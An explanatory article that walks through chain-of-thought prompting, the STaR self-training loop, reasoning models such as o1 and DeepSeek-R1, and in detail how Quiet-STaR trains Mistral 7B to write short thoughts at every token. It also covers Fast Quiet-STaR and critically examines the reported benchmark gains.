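# Inner Monologue and Self-Reflection in Language Models: Quiet-STaR and Later Methods

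## What it means for a model to think before it speaks

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers say that a model thinks when it produces intermediate material for its own use, such as a calculation before an answer, a plan between two actions, or a check on a draft. They call this material a thought or, in several of the earlier papers, a rationale. Most thoughts are ordinary text, but a few methods use internal numerical states instead. The user may see the thought, a summary of it, or nothing.

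Most methods that make a model think before it speaks do so at a few chosen moments. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model to write a short thought after every word or word-piece of ordinary web text. It builds on three older ideas: next-token prediction, chain of thought, and a training loop called STaR.

### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "running" might be split into "run" and "ning". Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. To train the model, developers run it over existing text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that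 the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This standard training task is called next-token prediction.

A small invented example shows how to score it. The text so far is "The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20, bought 6 more and", and the true continuation is "now has 9", which we can treat as three tokens. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The probability of the whole continuation is the product, 1/64. Products like this become absurdly small over a long text, so researchers add logarithms instead: −1.39 − 0.69 − 2.08 = −4.16. That sum is the log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better. Perplexity turns it into an average per token:

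$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{log-likelihood}}{\text{number of tokens}}\right) = \exp(4.16/3) = 4$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

Now suppose the model writes "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9" before it continues, and this raises the probability of "9" from 0.125 to 0.5. The log-likelihood improves to −2.77 and the perplexity falls to about 2.5. The whole gain comes from "9", because "now" and "has" needed no arithmetic. Spread over 300 tokens of otherwise easy text, the same gain would lower perplexity by less than half of one percent, so an average over ordinary text can barely change even when a thought is decisive for one token.

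### Chain of thought

The apple problem comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), which defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. Their method involves no training. At the time, people usually prompted a model by showing it a few solved examples, each a question followed by a bare answer. Wei and colleagues added the working to each answer. In one of their examples, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer spells out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model answered 27 to the apple problem when its examples had bare answers, but when they included the working, it wrote out its own steps and arrived at 9.

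With eight such examples, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that take two to eight steps. On the easiest one-step problems, the gain was very small or negative. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

Writing out the steps could help for two reasons. A model does a roughly fixed amount of work per token, so writing fifty tokens of working gives it more computation before it answers. The model can also read back the content of the steps as it continues. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by prompting the model to write only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem. Accuracy was about the same as when the model answered directly. It was also about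 the same when the reasoning came after the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the worked examples merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. Both results suggest that the content of the steps is what helps. However, these models had not been trained with dots, and a model trained on meaningless tokens might learn to use them.

### STaR: training a model on its own reasoning

Prompting left a gap. A model that reasoned from a handful of examples usually still scored below one that developers had fine-tuned (trained further on a chosen dataset) to give direct answers. Fine-tuning on written reasoning was the obvious remedy, but it required people to write thousands of rationales. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write them. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers,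 and a small set of worked examples, around ten. It then runs in a loop:

1. Show the model the worked examples and a question, and let it write a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the known one, keep the rationale. If it doesn't, throw the rationale away.
3. For each failed question, reveal the correct answer as a hint and ask for a rationale again. One question reads "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", with "grocery cart" marked as correct, and the rationale reasons from there that the answer should be a place for holding groceries. If the new attempt ends in the right answer, keep it, but delete the hint from the stored question.
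4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept from steps 2 and 3.
5. Go back to step 1 with the improved model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

The authors call step 3 rationalization. Without it the loop stalls, because a question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to training.

The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each.

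| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted, chain of thought | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, about thirty times larger, reached 73.0 on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on direct answers, so the loop made up for most of the difference in size. Hints made a difference on the commonsense questions but almost none on the word problems. The commonsense scores may be slightly high, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until it levelled off and reported the best result on the development set.

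STaR needs known answers because step 2 checks the model's answers against them and step 3 reveals them to the model. This limits it to curated collections of questions, and the check covers only the final answer. A model that guesses on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time, and its worthless rationale then goes into the training set with the good ones. The problem would be worse for questions with only two possible answers. STaR reports that sampling more randomly to collect more rationales produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that on addition problems the written steps eventually became nonsense. Quiet-STaR needs no answer key because it scores a thought by how well it helps predict the text that follows.

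### From STaR to reasoning models

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples of the right output. The model produces several outputs, a program gives each one a number (the reward), and training shifts the parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Someone still has to supply the scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training methods, gives the example of a model that must add up the prime numbers below 20. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77, whatever steps it took. For computer code, the rule can be a set of automatic tests.

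STaR comes close to this. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the direction in which to move the parameters for a question $x$ with known answer $y$ is the average, over sampled rationales $r$ and answers $\hat{y}$, of

$$\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}, r \mid x)$$

The first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so it removes failures just as the filter in step 2 does. STaR differs from the textbook version by taking only the model's most probable rationale for each question and training for many steps on one batch.

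The reasoning models that have become standard since 2024 and 2025 apply the same principle on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI gave few details of the training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave many. For a first version, R1-Zero, the Chinese company rewarded only two things: a correct final answer, and the placing of the reasoning between a pair of tags. The training program sampled 16 outputs per question and scored each against its group:

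$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$. An output below the group's average gets a negative score and becomes less probable, so R1-Zero learned from failures that STaR would have discarded. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its thoughts grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to go back over its own steps, often with the word "wait", although no one had shown it examples of doing so.

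As of late 2026, developers can no longer turn off thinking on several leading models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among them, and OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra without reasoning. As a result, outsiders can no longer run the simplest control, which is the same model without thinking.

### Where a thought stands and how long it lasts

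A thought can stand in four places.

- Before an answer, as in chain of thought, STaR and the reasoning models.
- At every token of a text, as in Quiet-STaR.
- Between actions. Asked about the weather in Paris, a model may think, call a weather service, think about the result and only then reply. Alternating thoughts with actions or with pieces of output is interleaved thinking.
- After an answer, to check or criticise it. A thought that examines something already written is a reflection. Reflections also turn up inside a long chain of thought, as R1-Zero's "wait" did, but a reflection on a finished answer can improve it only if the model then gets to revise.

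A model's earlier thoughts can be kept in the text it reads later or deleted. Anthropic keeps the thoughts from all earlier turns of a conversation on its recent models, but on older ones its system removes them once the user sends a new message. An example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation that covers GPT-5.5, keeps the user's messages and the model's replies but discards the reasoning. Retained thoughts take up room in the text the model can read at once, and customers pay for them as input. They can also be lost when a conversation switches models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 continues without the first model's thoughts because the second cannot read them.

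The broad subject here is persistent self-reflection, which is thinking that recurs throughout generation and that the model may carry forward. The thinking must recur, so a model that thinks once, answers and loses the thought does not qualify. The fullest case is an agent that thinks after each action and keeps every thought.

### Three questions for every case

On CommonsenseQA, STaR beat the same model prompted with chain of thought by 35.9 points and the same model fine-tuned on direct answers by 12.5. The second comparison is fairer because both models were trained on the dataset.

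It is hard to tell what causes the gain, because thinking, training and extra computation tend to come together. R1-Zero's score of 15.6% comes from the start of its training, so it doesn't show how the trained model would do without its thoughts. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and output length jumped at the same time. The higher limit clearly helped, but the jump alone doesn't show whether the gain came from the content of the added thoughts or from the added computation.

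How much a reader can learn from a model's thoughts depends on whether they reflect what determined the answer (faithfulness), whether they let the reader detect behaviour that matters (monitorability), and how much of them the reader can see. OpenAI decided in 2024 to hide o1's raw thoughts and show a summary, and Anthropic has a different model write the summaries that its customers see. Training can also make the thoughts less faithful. STaR's third step takes a justification for an answer that the researchers had supplied as a hint, deletes the hint, and trains the model on the result as though the reasoning had come first.

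## How Quiet-STaR trains a thought at every token

Quiet-STaR uses the words that come next in a web page instead of the answer key that STaR needed. One of the method's authors explained in *[PAPERS] Quiet-STaR*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that this makes the thoughts less tied to one domain.

Zelikman and colleagues published Quiet-STaR in March 2024. They took Mistral 7B, an open model that was already trained, and continued its training on random passages of 256 tokens. Most passages came from OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, because they expected more of the tokens there to benefit from reasoning. At every token, the model writes candidate thoughts and combines its predictions with and without each thought, and training then makes the more useful thoughts more probable. The paper calls these three stages think, talk and learn.

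### The objective

Quiet-STaR modifies next-token prediction by putting a thought between the text so far and the text that follows:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p_\theta\left(x_{i:n} \mid x_{0:i},\ \text{thought}_\theta(x_{0:i})\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_{0:i}$ is the text up to position $i$, and $x_{i:n}$ is the rest. The model writes the thought from $x_{0:i}$ alone. The symbol $\theta$ appears twice inside the brackets because the same model writes the thought and predicts the rest of the text.

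Zelikman and colleagues note that, in principle, thoughts give no advantage to a model that already predicts text perfectly. A thought adds no information about what comes next, because the model produces it from text it already has. In the apple problem, the numbers 23, 20 and 6 determine the answer, 9, and a perfect predictor would give "9" the right probability immediately. Real models are not perfect predictors, and a thought can break one hard prediction into several easier ones. The method therefore assumes that Mistral's mistakes on ordinary text come partly from too little computation at the hard spots, and that training can discover which intermediate steps help.

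### Think: growing a thought from every position

Quiet-STaR generates thoughts at every position in a text in parallel. Generating them one token at a time would take 3,072 steps for a 256-token passage, even with only one 12-token thought per position. Quiet-STaR avoids this because transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, predict the next token at every position when they process a text. One pass can therefore sample the first token of a thought at every position.

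The second token of each thought is harder to generate than the first. Zelikman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "the cat sat". A single pass might sample "yes" at the very beginning, "orange" after "the", "saw" after "the cat" and "down" after "the cat sat". Each is a reasonable next token for its own opening, but "yes orange saw down" isn't a coherent continuation of any of them. The program therefore has to extend each opening separately, using the token sampled for it.

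| Text up to this position | First sampled token | What the second token should follow |
|---|---|---|
| (beginning) | yes | yes |
| the | orange | the orange |
| the cat | saw | the cat saw |
| the cat sat | down | the cat sat down |

Tokens in a transformer get information from other tokens through attention, and a grid called the attention mask determines which tokens each one can draw on. Quiet-STaR extends this grid at each step of generating thoughts. A thought token can draw only on itself, the earlier tokens of its own thought, and the original text up to the point where that thought begins.

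Without these limits, the continuation of "the orange" would also draw on "yes" and "saw", and the thoughts would get mixed together. Worse, the continuation would have access to "cat", the token that a thought after "the" should help predict, and copying that token would be the easiest way to earn a high reward.

With the mask in place, each pass adds one token to every thought at once, so 12 large passes replace the 3,072 small steps. The program also stores the results of earlier passes to avoid recomputing them. Because of the mask's shape, a new token only has to be compared with one token from each earlier step of the thoughts, the one in its own thought. The program can therefore make 256 comparisons for each earlier step instead of the 65,536 in a full grid.

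The mask also prevents the thought after "cat" from accessing the thought after "the". The model thinks at every token but, at least in training, it uses each thought only for the few predictions that follow and then discards it. This matters for any comparison with later methods.

Every thought opens with a special start token and closes with a special end token. Zelikman and colleagues describe the start token as putting the model into a "thinking mode". Both tokens were new to Mistral, so training had to give them a meaning. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers gave both new tokens the embedding of the em dash, because writers often use it to mark a pause or an aside and Mistral had already learned that use. They also multiplied the gradients (the directions in which training moves the numbers) for these two embeddings by 100, so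 they would adapt faster than the rest of the model.

### Talk: mixing two predictions

At first, the thoughts make Mistral's predictions worse, because its training text did not contain sentences that break off for a dozen tokens of thought and then resume. If, from the first training step, the model had to rely on the predictions it makes after a thought, training would begin by making it worse at predicting text.

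Quiet-STaR therefore makes two predictions at each position, one with the thought and one without, and mixes them. A small three-layer network called the mixing head sets the proportions. Its inputs are two hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes just before it turns them into a prediction. One comes from the original text token and the other from the end-of-thought token. The output is a single weight $w$:

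$$\log p^{\text{talk}} = w \log p^{\text{base}} + (1 - w) \log p^{\text{thought}}$$

With $w = 1$ the thought has no effect, and with $w = 0$ the model relies on it entirely. Because the model mixes the logarithms of the two probabilities, the result is a weighted geometric mean, which the program then rescales so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. *Quiet-Star-Custom / modeling_quiet.py*, a third party's modified copy of the code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sets the last layer of the mixing head to zero before training. The model therefore starts with the same predictions it would make without thoughts, and the thoughts gain influence only as they prove useful during training.

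The mixing head was essential. When Zelikman and colleagues removed it and used only the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts and did not improve on any of the test questions. This is probably because ignoring a bad thought is much easier to learn than writing a good one. Once the model ignores its thoughts, no thought improves its predictions more than another, so training has no basis for rewarding one over another.

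### Learn: scoring a thought by what comes next

The probability of the next token is the simplest score for a thought, but it is often a poor one. In the apple problem, where the text continues "now has 9", the written-out arithmetic helps predict only the third token, "9", so a score based on the first token, "now", would show no benefit from the thought.

Quiet-STaR scores each thought on several true tokens, which requires an extra mechanism. In ordinary training, a mistake on a late token also corrects how the model processes earlier tokens, because the late token drew on them. Here the mask cuts that link. The prediction of "9" draws on the thought just before it but not on the thought two tokens earlier, so the earlier thought would get no credit. If the program let the model sample its own words after the earlier thought and then checked the probability of "9", the model might write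 "the cook" instead of "now has". Training it to predict "9" there would teach it to disregard the words it had just written.

The solution is teacher forcing, a standard technique in which the program supplies the true tokens whatever the model would have written. After the thought, the program inserts "now" and records the probability of "has", then inserts "has" and records the probability of "9". The mixing head sets a new weight for each prediction. The number of tokens to score is a setting. The objective formally covers all the remaining text, but the experiments mostly scored a few tokens, such as four or eight.

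With 12-token thoughts, scoring more than one token ahead raised accuracy by 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA and by only 0.3 on GSM8K, which could easily be noise. Scoring more than two tokens ahead did not improve accuracy further. Zelikman and colleagues had the impression that the thoughts became more coherent when they scored more tokens, but they did not measure this.

The program samples several thoughts at each position and compares them. For a thought $T_j$ after position $j$, with $m$ true tokens to predict, the reward is

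$$r_j = \log p_j^{\text{talk}}(x_{j+1:j+m}) - \overline{\log p_j^{\text{talk}}(x_{j+1:j+m})}$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the true tokens under the mixed prediction. The second is the average of that quantity over all the thoughts sampled at the same position. The original paper's notation doesn't specify whether to average the probabilities or their logarithms. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the second term as the mean log-likelihood, and Hugging Face's *modeling quiet*, a copy of the training code, computes it that way.

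It remains to turn the reward into a change in the parameters. A thought consists of discrete tokens, and a token cannot change by a small amount, so the program cannot calculate directly how a slightly different thought would have done. Zelikman and colleagues tried a well-known workaround that treats sampled tokens as if they varied smoothly, but over so many consecutive steps the gradients faded away. They settled on REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. It makes a thought more probable in proportion to its reward:

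$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_j = -r_j \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(T_j \mid x_{0:j}, \text{start token})$$

The minus sign is there because training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The reward applies to the whole thought, so if only one token in a 12-token thought helped, training still reinforces the other eleven.

### A worked example

Suppose the model gives a single true token a probability of 0.10 without a thought, 0.40 after sampled thought A, and 0.05 after sampled thought B. If the mixing head weights the predictions with and without a thought equally, then, ignoring the rescaling, the mixed probability is $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.40} = 0.20$ for A and $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.05} \approx 0.07$ for B.

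| | Thought A | Thought B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the thought | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Mixed with the no-thought 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.61 | −2.65 |
| Reward, measured against the mean of −2.13 | +0.52 | −0.52 |

Training makes A more probable. The formula would also make B less probable, but Zelikman and colleagues found that training was more stable when they left out all negative rewards. So B has no direct effect on the parameters, although it may lose a little probability as A gains some.

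Quiet-STaR acknowledges that leaving out the negative rewards may introduce some bias. For example, a habit such as guessing the name of a theorem might earn +1 in half of the places where it occurs and −1 in the other half, for an average reward of zero. Without the negative rewards, only the successes count, so training reinforces the habit. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, kept the negative scores when training R1-Zero.

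The no-thought probability of 0.10 does not affect the rewards here, because it shifts both log-likelihoods by the same amount. The rewards depend only on how the thoughts compare with each other. If A had led to a probability of 0.05 and B to 0.02, both would be worse than not thinking, but A would still earn about +0.23 and training would reinforce it.

A second term in the loss, the ordinary next-token loss on the mixed prediction, guards against this. If thoughts usually worsen predictions at some kind of position, this term moves the mixing weight back towards the no-thought prediction. It also gives Mistral normal training on web text throughout, so improvement during training does not by itself show that the thoughts helped.

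Zelikman and colleagues also tried the more obvious reward, the improvement over the no-thought prediction. They call this reward a strong baseline. Comparing several thoughts with each other did better by about 3 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.5 on GSM8K. Adding a third and fourth thought per position improved results by only 0.1 to 0.3 points over using two.

The size of the rewards depends on the mixing weight. With equal weights, A and B received rewards of plus and minus 0.52. If the mixing head gave the thoughts a weight of only 0.1, the rewards would shrink to plus and minus 0.10. With a weight of zero, even a thought that predicted the next token perfectly would receive no reward. This is a circular problem, because the mixing head learns how much to rely on thoughts from the ones the model writes, while the model learns what to write from rewards that depend on the mixing weight.

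Zelikman and colleagues regard this as perhaps the main source of instability in the method. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms reduce instability by learning to estimate future rewards, but early attempts with such algorithms were not promising because the rewards kept shifting as the mixing head changed. The team also tried giving the model separate output layers for thinking and talking, but instability prevented learning in every version, which is why the final design has so few added parts.

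### What the thoughts look like

Zelikman and colleagues show a few thoughts that helped the model predict text in OpenWebMath. One comes from a page about how magnesium reacts with nitrogen, just after the page has given the formula of magnesium nitride and started to explain that the compound "can be". The thought starts with a stray "1 --", continues "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is", and stops at the arrow after "Mg + N₂". The next words on the page are "formed by heating the metal".

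According to the Quiet-STaR paper, the thought recalls that the reaction starts from magnesium, which makes it easier to predict that the first step is to heat the metal. That is plausible, but the page had already named magnesium and nitrogen as the ingredients, and the thought adds no new fact. It might instead have helped by putting the words "reaction" and "forms" shortly before "formed". We can't tell from one example which explanation is right, and this one was picked because the thought had helped.

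In another example, a page about proofs reads "The first of these tends to", and the model generates the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult". The page continues with "trickiest for students". Zelikman and colleagues call thoughts like this near-continuations. The thought is a rough prediction of the text that follows, and it makes a word like "trickiest" less surprising. Few people would call that reasoning, but training rewards any thought that makes the following text more probable, whether it is a derivation or a good rough draft.

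Nothing in the loss requires the thoughts to be readable. They look like English because the same network writes both the thoughts and the text, and the ordinary next-token loss keeps its output close to normal language. Zelikman and colleagues write that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning in a thought matches what happens inside the model.

### Fixed length, fixed places, one model

The magnesium thought stops in the middle of an equation because its length was fixed in advance. The training code inserts the start token at the first step and the end token at a set later step, and it prevents the model from producing either one itself. Zelikman and colleagues write that the end token can be understood as telling the model when it is done thinking, but the model does not control when that happens. The Hugging Face page for *quietstar-8-ahead*, a model the team released, lists 8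 thought tokens before each output token. Other versions used 12 or 16. A calculation like "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9" would roughly fill 16 tokens, and a problem with five steps would not fit.

The model also cannot choose where to think, so it generates a thought at every token, even when one is unnecessary. Zelikman and colleagues give the example of "the person is run-", where the next token is almost certainly "ing". They suspect that extra thought makes little or no difference for most stretches of online text. Huang and colleagues measured the slowdown on Mistral. Generating 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt took 3.2 seconds without thoughts, 33.0 seconds with 8-token thoughts and 52.7 seconds with 16-token thoughts.

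The mixing head can discount a useless thought, but only after the model has written it. Zelikman and colleagues suggest moving the head before the thought to predict how useful it would be, so the program could skip thoughts that score below some threshold. They expect this to be harder to learn, since a thought is easier to judge once it exists.

*Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to choose where to think as it writes a program. The model can open a short block of thinking at any point. The base model never opened such blocks unprompted, and when prompted, it opened only about 0.2 to 0.5 per solution. After training, the model opened about 6 per solution on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and about 11 on problems from the practice site LeetCode. The blocks averaged around 23 tokens. Unlike Quiet-STaR, this model also produces a longer chain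 of thought before it starts to write the program.

Zelikman and colleagues tested Quiet-STaR on only one model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They expected better models to benefit more, as had often happened with other reasoning methods, but did not test this. Huang and colleagues later applied the method to Qwen2.5 7B, which is about the same size. Their Quiet-STaR training runs lasted only 100 steps, and they estimate that the original Mistral result came from Quiet-STaR training on about 200,000 tokens of text, the length of a long novel. Both models had finished their normal training before Quiet-STaR training began. It is still unknown whether a model could learn to think this way from the start of its training.

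## What Quiet-STaR gained, and a test without the thoughts

Zelikman and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to think at every token, then tested it on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the two question sets from the STaR experiments. They did not fine-tune it on either set or include solved examples in the prompt. These are their results, in percent.

| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
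| Original model | 36.3 | 5.9 |
| After Quiet-STaR on C4 | 42.6 | 8.1 |
| After Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 47.2 | 10.9 |

Training on C4, a large collection of general web pages, produced roughly half the gain as training on OpenWebMath, which fits the expectation that technical pages contain more tokens worth thinking about. Scores also rose as the thoughts got longer.

### What the scores measure

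The GSM8K scores are so low because the model had to give the final answer to a multi-step problem immediately, with only a short thought before each token of the answer. The original Mistral reached 40.6% on a sample of the same problems when it wrote out its steps and the answer was chosen by majority vote over eight attempts.

On CommonsenseQA, the answer is a single letter. The model also generates thoughts while reading the question but discards them, so only the thought just before the letter can affect the answer. If that thought produced the whole 10.9-point gain, it did so with at most 16 tokens per question.

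Zelikman and colleagues scored each question by the probability of the correct answer, given that the model produces an answer, rather than by ordinary accuracy. They did this because Mistral, without solved examples to show the format, might not reply with a letter at all. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.10, the other four have 0.025 each, and the remaining 0.80 goes to other words. The five letters add up to 0.20, so the question scores 0.10/0.20, or 50%. Huang and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, print a formula that works this way. A model can therefore raise its score by becoming more confident in answers it already favoured, without getting any more questions right.

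The procedure does guarantee that a direct answer contains no written reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, models could still reason in writing when they were meant to answer directly. This can hide most of the effect of chain of thought. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over direct answers when they only asked it to give the answer alone, and 16.0 points when they started the direct answer for it and cut it off after a few words.

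### Which tokens improved, and compared with what

On average, thoughts barely improved the prediction of tokens in ordinary text. Zelikman and colleagues plotted how much the thoughts changed each token's log-probability. Most tokens showed little change, but predictions improved substantially for a small share of hard tokens. In one example, a forum post about trigonometry, it seemed to them that thoughts helped most where the model had to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Thoughts made predictions worse at other tokens in the same post.

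This is the pattern one would hope for, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because large gains can only occur on hard tokens. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 in log-probability, while a token at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. There is also a selection effect. If two equally good models make different mistakes, the second will look better on the tokens where the first did worst. Ranking the tokens by how hard they are for a third model would avoid this selection effect.

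Zelikman and colleagues also trained Mistral on the same web text without thoughts, to separate the gains on the two question sets from the effect of ordinary training. They conclude that the thinking model did better than this baseline, but they show the baseline only as a curve and don't give its scores in the text. The gains they quote, 10.9 and 5.0 points, are relative to the original Mistral, so they overstate the contribution of the thoughts if the baseline improved at all.

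Several of the curves also fall late in training. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts may change, because nothing in the training rewards correct answers to these questions. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained Quiet-STaR for 150 steps. GSM8K accuracy peaked around step 100, where their main runs stopped. Neither paper mentions using separate questions to decide when to stop, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

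An appendix to Quiet-STaR adjusts the curves for computation by plotting the scores against the number of passes through the model instead of training steps, again without stating figures. A training step with 16-token thoughts requires about twice as many passes as one with 8-token thoughts, so plotting by training steps favours long thoughts. The adjusted plot helps to show which thought length makes the best use of computation during training. But Zelikman and colleagues cite the appendix when they discuss the computation needed to generate many extra tokens before every output token, which the appendix does not address. A fair test would give the no-thought model the same amount of computation when it answers.

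### Thoughts inside a chain of thought

A model trained with Quiet-STaR can also generate silent thoughts while it writes an ordinary chain of thought. Zelikman and colleagues prompted the models with "Let's think step by step", sampled eight solutions to each problem and took the majority answer. On 128 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.7% with 8-token thoughts.

Those percentages correspond to 52 and 61 correct answers, so the result rests on a difference of nine problems. The standard error of each figure, which is the typical amount by which it would vary from one random sample of problems to another, is

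$$\sqrt{\frac{0.406 \times 0.594}{128}} \approx 0.043 \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.477 \times 0.523}{128}} \approx 0.044$$

or about 4 points each. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.044^2} \approx 0.062$. The gain of 7 points is then little more than one standard error, and a 95% interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 19.

Both models probably answered the same 128 problems, which makes the comparison more precise. Whether chance could explain the gain then depends on how often only one of the two models solved a problem. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if Quiet-STaR solved 13 problems that the original model missed and missed 4 that the original solved, but quite a plausible one if those counts were 30 and 21. Zelikman and colleagues do not report these counts, so the result is encouraging but does not establish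 an improvement.

The Quiet-STaR paper also prints five sampled solutions from each of three models to a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, where the correct answer is $18 a day. The original Mistral reached $18 once, then generated a new problem. Mistral trained on OpenWebMath without thoughts also got it right once. Quiet-STaR got it right four times, in short, orderly steps, and on its other attempt repeated the same line until the end of the printed text. This is one of the few places where output from the baseline trained on the same text appears, but a single problem can't tell us much.

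Huang and colleagues found that 8-token thoughts made generation about ten times slower. In the time it takes to write eight solutions with silent thoughts, the original Mistral could write about 80 without them and take a vote over all of those. In their tests, its accuracy rose from 28.5% with two votes to 40.3% with five and 43.3% with six. The gains must level off at some point, but neither paper tested whether silent thoughts beat extra votes in the same amount of time.

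### Attempts to repeat the result

Huang and colleagues came closest to independently replicating Quiet-STaR, which they needed as a comparison for their own method. They followed the original settings and raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.4% to 45.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 4.9% to 9.8% on GSM8K. Both gains are within about a point of the originals. The procedure as a whole therefore seems to work, but they report no model trained on the same text without thoughts, so their results do not show what caused the gains.

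A smaller test is harder to interpret. In *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning*, Abdelhameed and Halim (2024) ran Mistral 7B on 128 GSM8K problems with six votes per problem. The original model scored 10.2% in 52 seconds, and Quiet-STaR scored 32.0% in 555 seconds. The difference is far too large to be sampling error. But the original model scored about 30 points higher in the other two papers, which is above even the Quiet-STaR score here, so something in the setup probably handicapped it. Abdelhameed and Halim also complain that the documentation for running Quiet-STaR is incomplete, and note that some of the thoughts were unreadable.

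### Fast Quiet-STaR

Huang and colleagues set out to keep the gain while removing the cost. They released Fast Quiet-STaR in May 2025 and published it in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, that November. Their idea was that short thoughts are harder to learn than long ones, because the model has to fit the same reasoning into less space. So they trained in stages:

1. Train ordinary Quiet-STaR with 16 thought tokens, scoring each thought on the next 8 tokens of text, for 100 steps.
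2. Continue from that model with 12 thought tokens and 4 scored tokens, for 50 steps.
3. Continue with 8 thought tokens and 4 scored tokens, for another 50 steps.
4. Start a model from the result and train it to predict the next token without writing any thought.

The last stage uses the thinking model from stage 3 as a reference. The reward at each token is

$$r_j = \mathcal{L}^{\text{thinking}}_j - \mathcal{L}^{\text{no thought}}_j$$

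where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the true token. The reward is positive when the no-thought model predicts the token better than the thinking model does. Huang and colleagues describe this as teaching the model to match the thinking version's predictions, but the printed formula doesn't quite do that. Where the thinking version does better, the reward is negative, and the update would make the true token less probable. If they dropped negative rewards, as the original Quiet-STaR did, the model would learn only from tokens on which it already beats the thinking version.

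They tested every version on four question sets: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and SIQA (social situations). The table gives average scores in percent and the time Mistral took to produce its first token after a 256-token prompt.

| Version | Thought tokens | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Time to first token (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 32.0 | 48.7 | 0.028 |
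| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2 | 57.5 | 0.738 |
| Quiet-STaR | 12 | 37.7 | 52.8 | 0.550 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5 | 49.3 | 0.305 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 12 | 43.1 | 55.1 | 0.550 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 41.7 | 53.5 | 0.305 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final | none | 41.0 | 54.4 | 0.028 |

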